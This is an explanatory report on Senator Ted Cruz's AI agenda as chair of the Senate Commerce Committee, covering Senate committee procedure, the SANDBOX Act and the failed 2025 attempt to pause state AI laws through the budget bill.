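# Ted Cruz's AI agenda in the Senate Commerce Committee and the SANDBOX Act

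## How a Senate committee chair can advance or stop a bill

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, became chair of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in January 2025. The committee handles technology policy, so the Senate sends it many of the bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Kraus (2026) wrote in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that Cruz might be the most influential senator on AI, and credited him with guiding the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

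Cruz wanted Congress to rely on existing law and add few new duties for AI companies. In September 2025 he published a framework for this "light-touch" strategy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* announced both the framework and its first bill, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request temporary waivers of federal regulations. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* lists the framework's five headings, one of which is to prevent a "patchwork" of AI regulation. In practice that meant a federal law overriding the states' AI laws, which lawyers call preemption.

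This program mattered a good deal to senators with a different aim, a law against catastrophic harm from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). The harms they had in mind included help with mass-casualty weapons and a loss of human control over the systems. A bill of this kind would typically require testing, standards or licenses for a technology sold across the country, and those subjects mostly belong to the Commerce Committee. Its sponsor had to win Cruz over, write the bill so that it went to another committee, or find a way past the committees. Senate procedure allows all three, though some are much harder than they look.

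### Which committee receives a bill

The Senate normally sends a new bill to one committee, a step called referral. Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* lists the subjects that belong to each committee. Under Rule XVII, a bill that touches several committees' subjects, as most AI bills do, goes to the committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in it.

The presiding officer formally decides which committee receives a bill, and senators can appeal. In practice, the Parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, makes the decision, usually without discussion on the floor. According to Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress), a bill's predominant subject is generally the one that takes up the most text. In his example,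 a bill mainly about forests on state, tribal or private land goes to the Agriculture Committee, and a bill mainly about federal forests goes to Energy and Natural Resources, even if each has some provisions on the other kind of land. Taxes are an exception. Any revenue provision, however short, sends the whole bill to the Finance Committee, so a frontier-risk bill that taxed developers to pay for its regulator would probably never reach Commerce.

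The subjects in the table below come from Rule XXV, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The AI bills in the last column are examples, not actual referrals.

| Committee | Some of its subjects | An AI bill that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce; communications; consumer products and services; technology research and policy; standards and measurement | Safety testing or licensing of frontier models |
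| Judiciary | Civil and criminal proceedings; civil liberties; copyright; monopolies | A right to sue developers for harm |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Export controls; defense production; financial institutions | Limits on selling AI chips abroad |
| Armed Services | Common defense; the Department of Defense; military research | Limits on AI in weapons |
| Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | Labor; public health; biomedical research; equal employment opportunity | Reporting of jobs lost to AI |
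| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organization of the executive branch; civil service; government information | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI |

A sponsor can consult these lists when drafting a bill. Choosing a different agency to run the program has limited effect on which committee gets the bill, because the lists mostly go by subject. The Commerce Department administers many of the country's export controls, yet a bill on export controls belongs to the Banking Committee. Similarly, giving AI evaluations to the Department of Energy would not by itself take a bill away from the Commerce Committee if most of it still concerned testing commercial software. The Department of Defense is an exception because the Armed Services Committee's list includes the department itself.

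Which statute a bill amends probably matters more. Earlier referrals serve as precedents, so a bill that amends an existing law tends to go to the committee that handled that law's previous amendments. In a 1977 floor speech that Oleszek quotes, Senator Howard Cannon described how committees had exploited this. They added provisions from outside their jurisdiction to bills before them, and once those provisions became law, later proposals to change them would likely come back to the same committee. The Senate adopted a rule against such committee amendments that year. An AI bill that amends the federal judicial code would likely go to the Judiciary Committee. One that amends the statute of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the government's technical work on AI testing, would likely go to Commerce.

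A sponsor can therefore influence which committee receives a bill but can't guarantee it. Narrow bills set the clearest precedents for referral. A frontier-risk bill that combined licensing, lawsuits and export limits could plausibly go to any of three committees, depending on which part is longest. Two committees can also share a bill, but this is rare and usually requires a unanimous consent agreement. The Senate made such an agreement in 1988 to send legislation on certain National Science Foundation programs first to the committee now called HELP and then to Commerce.

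### What the chair decides

Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks which ones get attention during each two-year Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) treats the chair as the committee's chief agenda-setter. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule, and it then dies when the Congress ends unless its supporters find another route.

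Hearings are the most visible part of this power. The chair controls their timing and agenda, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains, and can use them to present a proposal to colleagues and the press. Cruz did this with his SANDBOX Act. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) reported that he unveiled the bill on September 10, 2025, the day of a Commerce hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under a provision summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* (2018), a majority of the committee's minority-party members can choose the witnesses for at least one day if they ask before the hearing ends. They cannot use this provision to make the chair call a hearing.

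A bill can advance without a hearing, but to leave committee it normally needs a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. The chair chooses both the bill and the base text, the version that members amend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024), the base text can be the bill as introduced, a complete substitute, or a draft that nobody has introduced. So a chair who is willing to act on an issue can still replace a colleague's bill with his own version, and the colleague then needs the votes to change it back.

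To advance a bill, the chair needs a majority of the committee to be physically present for the final vote and a majority of those present to support it. Party ratios on committees roughly match the whole Senate's, so in a closely divided Senate, a few defections from the chair's party can block a bill.

Members can try to force a reluctant chair to hold a meeting. Three of them may request one in writing, and if the chair does not schedule it within three days, a majority of the committee can call it themselves. They rarely do, and the chair still presides and decides whom to recognize. The Congressional Research Service cites as its example a September 1997 meeting of the Foreign Relations Committee, whose printed record is titled "History of Presidential Nominees Not Receiving Confirmation Hearings". The possibility that members will call a meeting may make a chair more accommodating.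 For a frontier-risk bill, this route would have required some of Cruz's fellow Republicans to openly join the Democrats against him.

### Ways past the committee

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a committee vote, if no senator objects. Many uncontroversial bills pass this way. It rarely works when the committee chair opposes the bill, because the chair can object like any other senator. The chair can often avoid objecting in public by placing a hold, a private warning to the majority leader that usually keeps anyone from requesting unanimous consent.

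Floor amendments are a better prospect because a Senate amendment usually does not have to concern the same subject as the bill it amends. A senator whose AI bill has stalled in Commerce can offer its text as an amendment to an unrelated bill, provided that a suitable bill is on the floor and the leaders' agreement on debate allows it.

The natural targets for attaching AI provisions are bills that Congress feels it must pass each year, such as spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Armed Services Committee writes the Senate's NDAA, so the Commerce chair does not control its text, but he still has some influence over it. Oleszek notes that a committee planning to report a bill with matter from another committee's field will usually consult that committee first, and that a bill with an unresolved dispute of this kind is likely to wait until someone resolves it.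 Cruz could also use the NDAA to pursue preemption, just as others could use it to pursue safety rules.

Rule XIV offers a more direct way around a committee chair. A senator, usually the majority leader, objects to further proceedings on a bill after its second reading, and the bill goes onto the Senate's calendar without being referred to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rule XIV Procedure for Placing Measures Directly on the Senate Calendar* (2025) describes a case from November 2025, during a lapse in government funding. Majority Leader John Thune asked for a second reading of a bill to pay federal workers, objected to his own request, and objected again the next day, which placed the bill on the calendar. The calendar only lists bills that the Senate may consider, so someone still has to bring the bill up, and Oleszek thinks it would likely need the relevant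 committee's support to get attention on the floor.

### Sixty votes and the budget exception

A bill with the chair's full support still faces a harder test on the floor. A simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so opponents can hold up a bill indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. To stop them, at least 16 senators must sign a motion for cloture, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 members, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of debate follow before a simple majority can pass the bill. Supporters may have to go through this once to bring up the bill and again to reach a final vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017), the threat of a filibuster may lead the majority leader not to call up a bill, or lead sponsors to accept changes they dislike. Republicans held 53 seats when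 Cruz became chair, so his bills needed at least seven votes from the other side to overcome a filibuster. Democrats won the majority in November 2026 and will have the same difficulty, since Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, counted them four votes short of 60.

Budget reconciliation is the main exception to the cloture requirement for legislation. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a stated amount, but cannot dictate the policies they use to do so. Those committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. The Senate limits debate on that bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it without a cloture vote. Congress has considered 29 such bills since 1980 and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research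 Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). A chair whose committee receives an instruction can therefore propose text for a bill that may need no votes from the other party.

The Byrd rule limits what reconciliation text may contain. Any senator can challenge a provision as "extraneous" to the budget, and if the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed while the rest of the bill survives. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes. Two of the rule's six tests matter most for AI policy. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Parliamentarian reviews drafts in advance and can draw fine distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) gives an example from 2015, when the Parliamentarian advised that a reconciliation bill could not repeal the requirement to have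 health insurance but could cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. A plain ban on state AI laws would have trouble with both tests. A condition on federal grants has a better chance, which is why the 2025 attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws took the form of a condition on federal money. The Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### Waiver, preemption and declining to regulate

Cruz's program has three distinct parts, though people often describe them all as "deregulation". They affect different laws, and a committee chair has much more power over some than others.

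As Hendrix and Lennett describe it, the SANDBOX Act would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set up a program in which AI developers apply to have federal regulations waived or modified while they test a product or offer it temporarily. The regulations would still apply to everyone else. Waiving a federal rule does not by itself exempt a company from a state law on the same subject.

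A preemption bill overrides state law and need not change any federal regulation. It can replace state laws with a strict or lenient federal standard, or remove them without replacing them. Much of the argument over preemption is about which of these Congress would do. If the committee files a written report on such a bill, it must state in the report how far the bill would override state law.

Declining to regulate means that Congress adds no new federal duties. Existing federal rules continue to apply, and states remain free to legislate, as many did on AI while Congress passed little. Unlike waivers and preemption, this approach requires no legislation, so a chair can go a long way toward it by not scheduling bills. For waivers and preemption, Cruz had to get a bill through both chambers and past the president, which outside reconciliation meant persuading Democrats. Senators who wanted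 safety duties for frontier models needed his committee to act, and their votes on preemption were among the few things he could not get without them.

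## Cruz's approach to AI before and after he became chair, 2023 to May 2025

Cruz developed most of his AI program while Democrats controlled the Senate. In 2023 and 2024 he was the Commerce Committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, was the chair. He was already interested in AI in 2016, when he convened a hearing at which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman spoke. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in his testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) that Brockman had estimated human-level AI was 10 to 100 years away.

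As ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz argued that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology. In a hearing statement titled *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he compared calls to regulate AI with earlier panics about cars, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines, and said people had adapted each time. Cars are an awkward example, since governments came to license drivers and set vehicle safety standards.

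Cruz's main target was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told federal agencies to write standards and guidance for AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He attacked Biden's approach in "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", a 2024 op-ed written with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. The op-ed opens with praise for President Clinton's light-touch approach, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

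Cruz also argued that AI companies were asking for regulation because it protects large companies from competition, a result known as regulatory capture. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, his opening statement for a markup in July 2024, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs play up the dangers of their own products and then place former employees in Congress and the executive branch to write the rules. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and wanted any AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", but he accepted that Congress could act on some risks, such as cybersecurity flaws and sexual deepfakes.

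### The July 2024 markup

The committee approved ten AI-related bills at that markup, on July 31, 2024, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The votes below come from the committee's published results (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

| Bill | Main purpose | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Voice vote |
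| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national AI research resource | 19–7 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Guardrails for the riskiest non-defense uses | Voice vote |
| VET AI Act | Validation and evaluation of AI systems | Voice vote |
| NSF AI Education Act | Education and scholarships | Voice vote |
| TEST AI Act | Improve the government's capacity to test AI | Voice vote, in a block |
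| Take It Down Act | Removal of nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes | Voice vote, in a block |
| Promoting US Leadership in Standards Act | Counter China's influence in standards bodies | Voice vote, in a block |
| Small Business AI Training Act | Training for small businesses | Voice vote, in a block |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act | Public education about AI | Voice vote, in a block |

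The main dispute was over the Future of AI Innovation Act. Cantwell had introduced it with two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024). The Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute without a statute, so a later president could close it. The bill would have made the institute permanent and had it develop standards and voluntary guidelines.

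Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week. Their support fits Cruz's theory of regulatory capture, although the companies may just have seen little to fear in voluntary guidelines. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, also praised the bill, along with three others from the markup, in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024).

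Cruz said the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He proposed to strike the institute from the bill and to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit authorization from Congress. Both amendments failed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The firm described Cruz's amendments in general as unsuccessful, but Transformer reported that several passed. One that passed would have required the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing rules or guidance that call for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way". Critics saw it as an attempt to undo protections in Biden's order, according to IT Brew (2024). The bill left committee with both the institute and this prohibition, which many Democrats probably disliked.

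Timing was another obstacle. The committee finished just before the August recess of an election year, and Mintz thought passage very unlikely, although Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had talked about openings in September and December. Republicans won the Senate in November, which gave Cruz good reason to wait until he was chair. At the May 2025 hearing, Cantwell complained that seven of the bills "got stuck in the lame duck" (the session after the election) because, she thought, Cruz had not been ready to negotiate over them.

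One of the ten bills, the Take It Down Act, did pass the Senate in those weeks. Cruz had introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On December 3, 2024, the Senate took it up by unanimous consent, adopted a substitute text that Schumer offered on Cruz's behalf, and passed it by voice vote, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The House did not pass it before the Congress ended, so the sponsors had to start again in 2025, and by the May hearing a new version was on its way to President Trump. The Senate had time in December 2024 for an AI bill that Cruz wanted, which supports Cantwell's complaint, though a narrow bill on deepfakes was also much easier to agree on than a new federal institute.

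### The letter on foreign influence

On November 21, 2024, about two weeks after the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. He argued that the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it to the Justice Department.

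Cruz listed the centre's political activities: commenting on federal AI policy, speaking at a Senate forum, lobbying officials in Washington and co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. To show that the centre was foreign, he pointed to its British leadership and described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office". He linked it to the British government through the conference and some research collaborations, but cited no instruction or payment from that government.

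Cruz's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), presented the letter as a call for a Justice Department investigation. His requests in the letter were more modest. He asked for the centre's registration date, if it had one, and the department's communications with it, to help his own investigation.

Much of the letter is about censorship. Cruz wrote that some "technocrats and academics" define AI safety in terms of disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and that rules against those risks would let officials control what people say. Federal guidance on generative AI gave him some basis for this, since it listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks. But the San Francisco conference was about frontier models and how their developers should set thresholds for severe risks. Cruz treated both as parts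 of one European campaign to regulate American technology. On that view, even a frontier-risk bill unrelated to speech would be suspect.

### The 1990s internet as a model

Cruz made his historical argument most fully when he opened the May 2025 hearing. He said that in the 1990s the United States chose to regulate the internet lightly, while Europe regulated heavily. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996, Clinton negotiated trade agreements that protected American technology, and Congress stopped states from taxing the internet in 1998. By his account, the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one was more than 50 percent larger by 2025.

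Cruz was broadly right about Clinton, whose administration argued in its 1997 framework for electronic commerce that the private sector should lead and that any government rules should be predictable and minimal. But he called the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 a ten-year moratorium, when it originally ran for three years. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The law was also narrow. It barred new state taxes on internet access and discriminatory taxes on online commerce, but states could still enforce their consumer protection and fraud laws against internet companies. It is a good precedent for a federal limit on one kind of state tax, but a much weaker one for stopping states from regulating the safety of a technology.

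Congress also wrote new rules for the internet in the same years. The 1996 telecommunications law contained Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which websites remove infringing material when copyright owners notify them, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before websites collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission applied its existing powers against deceptive business practices. Like the copyright law, Cruz's Take It Down Act has platforms remove material after they receive a notice.

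The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cruz credited nearly all of America's extra growth to technology and shale energy, and shale has nothing to do with internet policy. Others at the hearing explained the technology part differently. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought America's biggest advantage over 50 years had been its ability to attract the world's best people and give them access to venture capital. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, pointed out that publicly funded research had created the internet. Light regulation may well have helped too, but comparing two economies can't show how much.

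Some of the doubts about the 1990s model came from Cruz's own party. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. Altman answered, "I would say not particularly." Moreno wanted a framework for AI early on, so that Congress would not repeat the mistake. Smith said that because the United States never passed a national privacy law and Europe passed two, most American companies of any size now follow European rules at home as well. If he is right, declining to regulate can leave American companies following foreign rules.

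Lawfare questioned whether deregulation is the best way to compete with China. It noted that the CHIPS Act, a complicated law that supports domestic chip manufacturing, had strengthened America's position in AI. It also argued that constraints on AI companies might increase public trust and so speed up adoption.

For frontier models, the analogy depends mainly on whether Congress can safely wait to act. Legislators could fix problems with online shopping after they appeared, but frontier-risk bills deal with harms that nobody could fix afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Cruz answered in 2024 that no one had seen AI cause such damage. This is a fair objection to rules based on speculation, but it would apply equally well until the first disaster.

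### The hearing of May 8, 2025

By the time Cruz held the hearing, Trump had revoked Biden's order and Cruz controlled the committee's agenda. The witnesses were Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Cruz said he would soon release a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which became the SANDBOX Act. He said the bill would also "prevent needless state overregulation", but the version he introduced in September covered only federal rules.

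Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be for America to require government approval before companies release AI. He said California's SB 1047, a bill on safety protocols for the largest models, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", though the state legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Altman said a prior-approval system would be "disastrous", and Su agreed. Smith warned against pre-approval by states in particular, and Intrator said a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

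In May 2023, Altman had urged another Senate panel to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the 2025 hearing as a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't. He said "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

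The sharper disagreement was about technical standards. Cruz called them a "code word for regulations". When Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards, Su, Intrator and Smith said yes, and Altman said they could be helpful but weren't necessary. Young, the Republican who had co-sponsored Cantwell's 2024 bill, worried that other countries would write standards without consulting the United States. Smith agreed, saying "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing." Young thought this was consistent with a light-touch approach.

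Other Democrats raised specific harms. Edward Markey of Massachusetts wanted companies to test for discrimination before they deploy algorithms that decide mortgage or job applications, and Gary Peters of Michigan asked about job losses. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested voluntary evaluations by independent testers, which Altman supported. Republicans asked more about energy, permits and China. Catastrophic risk came up only briefly, such as when Smith said that chip export rules should guard against anyone using a model to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon.

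All four witnesses favored one set of federal rules over many state ones, which was largely what Cruz wanted. Altman told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult, and none of the others disagreed. Cruz ended by asking whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Su wanted "thoughtful regulation" at the federal level, and Intrator agreed with both. Smith said yes and connected the idea to Cruz's op-ed with Gramm. Smith also wanted the federal government to take the lead on product safety and reviews before release. None of the witnesses asked Congress to block state laws without replacing them. Within days, House Republicans added a ten-year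 moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill.

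## The attempt to pause state AI laws through the budget bill, May to July 2025

*Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, traces the idea of pausing state AI laws to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" for the R Street Institute in May 2024. Cruz used the same phrase when he questioned witnesses at his hearing on May 8, 2025. Five days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a moratorium as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Over the next seven weeks, Cruz rewrote the moratorium several times, first to satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills and then to win over a Republican colleague.

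### The House ban

The House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban would have lasted ten years and covered both existing and new laws.

The proposed pause also covered much more than chatbots and frontier models. Its definition of an "automated decision system" included any computational process that used statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result materially influenced a human decision. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the same definition in the Senate version could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

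The House version would have let states keep laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, general laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. But the loosely drafted text joined the first two conditions with "and", so on a literal reading an ordinary consumer protection law would also have had to promote AI to survive.

The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. None of that money went to the states, so the ban would have bound them with nothing in return. The House passed the whole bill in May by 215 votes to 214, according to CIO Dive. In the Senate, the ban looked likely to fail the Byrd rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of reconciliation bills.

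### Cruz's broadband condition

Cruz published a Senate version on June 5. It made the moratorium a condition of the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet access in underserved areas under the 2021 infrastructure law. Roll Call (2025) reported that a committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change.

The advocacy group TCAI printed the draft in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD grants on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. It barred the Commerce Department from obligating (legally committing) any money under the BEAD statute to a state that enforced AI laws. If a state broke this condition, the department could also "deobligate", or take back, grants it had already awarded.

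Cruz's committee described the ban as a condition on funding, which implied that a state could keep its AI laws by turning down the money. The draft didn't clearly allow this. The clause containing the ban did not mention funding and applied to every "eligible entity", which in the BEAD statute means every state. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore read it as binding all states, whether or not they took the money.

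The draft also dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. In a later report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the think tank argued that this could have blocked a Utah law extending the state's definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

### The parliamentarian's decisions

On June 21, the parliamentarian decided that the provision complied with the Byrd rule and would need only a simple majority. Axios (2025) reported the decision, citing an announcement by Senate Democrats. Many people in Washington had expected the opposite. Jason Van Beek, a former aide to Majority Leader Thune, told Obsolete he was shocked. He was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

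At about the same time, Cruz revised the text. He renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept its length at ten years. His committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, called the $500 million program "optional" and said it would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection.

The two sides disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz said it covered only the new $500 million, although an aide to his committee had said on June 5 that it would also apply to BEAD money that the department had not yet obligated. By late June the department had obligated all the original money to the states, so the condition no longer seemed to apply to it.

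Cantwell thought the money was still at risk. The states had not yet committed it to the internet providers that would build the networks, and she argued that the revised text could stop them from doing so. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, the department could freeze Utah's money, take it back and offer it again with the AI condition attached, even if Utah never asked for any of the new funds.

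Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, largely agreed with her. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they thought a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion.

The parliamentarian reopened her review that week. On June 27, she advised that the provision complied with the Byrd rule only if its conditions applied solely to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz welcomed the decision and declared the issue settled.

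Cruz published another revision the next day, limiting the pause to states that received some of the new money. The Center for American Progress thought this fixed nearly all of the problem. But a state that took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law could still lose its original BEAD allocation too, which is hard to reconcile with the parliamentarian's advice.

Cantwell's office also argued that the Commerce Department could pressure states to join the program. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it said, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong".

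Arnold and Bullock raised a separate problem that got less attention. An AI company could probably have sued to block a state law without waiting for the Commerce Department to withdraw any money. Federal courts have let private companies sue to stop states from enforcing laws that a federal statute overrides. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit in 1992 under the Airline Deregulation Act, and Cruz's text used similar language. Arnold and Bullock thought letting companies sue also broke the Byrd rule, because a right for third parties to sue is hard to describe as a condition of a grant.

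The broadband condition was also poorly targeted, because Cruz and other conservatives mostly objected to laws in Democratic states such as California and New York, which could most easily afford to refuse the money. Obsolete pointed out that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, equal to 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. The condition would probably have jeopardized Texas's share of the new money too, according to The Texas Tribune, because Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law.

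### The compromise with Marsha Blackburn

Blackburn was among the moratorium's leading Republican opponents. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that protects artists against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz. The deal shortened the pause to five years and added exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*.

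| Version | Length | States covered | Federal money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May | 10 years | All | None, since the ban did not depend on funding |
| Cruz's first draft, June 5 | 10 years | All BEAD recipients, and arguably every state regardless | The new $500 million and unobligated BEAD money, with a power to take back existing grants |
| "Temporary pause" draft, late June | 10 years | Disputed | $500 million according to Cruz, all $42.45 billion according to Cantwell |
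| Revised draft, June 28 | 10 years | States that took new money | A state's share of the $500 million, plus its original allocation if it took any |
| Blackburn–Cruz amendment, June 29 | 5 years | States that took new money | The same as on June 28 |

The exemptions had a serious flaw. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), lists laws on those subjects as examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing. But it protects such laws only where they address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

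The ELVIS Act was written to stop AI imitations of singers, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that it would most likely have lost its protection, along with other laws that Blackburn wanted to save. They also considered whether the condition might apply only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law, but thought the punctuation suggested otherwise. Common law is also so general that it would rarely single out AI.

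A court might have been more generous to the states, since a reading that defeats most of the laws the drafters named makes the list rather pointless. But states would have had to win that argument case by case, against companies with good reason to sue. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same objection, arguing that many recent child safety laws burden AI and algorithms by design because states wrote them in response to those technologies. The committee's Democrats included the coalition's statement in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

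Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day of announcing it, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On the Senate floor she also mentioned objections from governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members.

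### The 99–1 vote

Early on July 1, during a long series of votes on amendments, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests", in which he included China, Governor Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. He then withdrew the joint amendment and proposed that the Senate adopt by voice vote Blackburn's other amendment, offered with Cantwell, which would remove the whole provision. He said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter.

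Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

The vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed a pause. Cruz had already given up, so his allies could gain nothing by voting to keep the provision and would have had to defend that vote at home. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the pause, also thought the vote did not reflect near-unanimous opposition to overriding state laws. It attributed the defeat to poor drafting and the effort to fit the provision into reconciliation.

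Some supporters of a pause objected to tying it to broadband grants. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics wrote in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* that ill-conceived state AI laws "deserve a pause" but that linking the pause to the grants would set a bad precedent.

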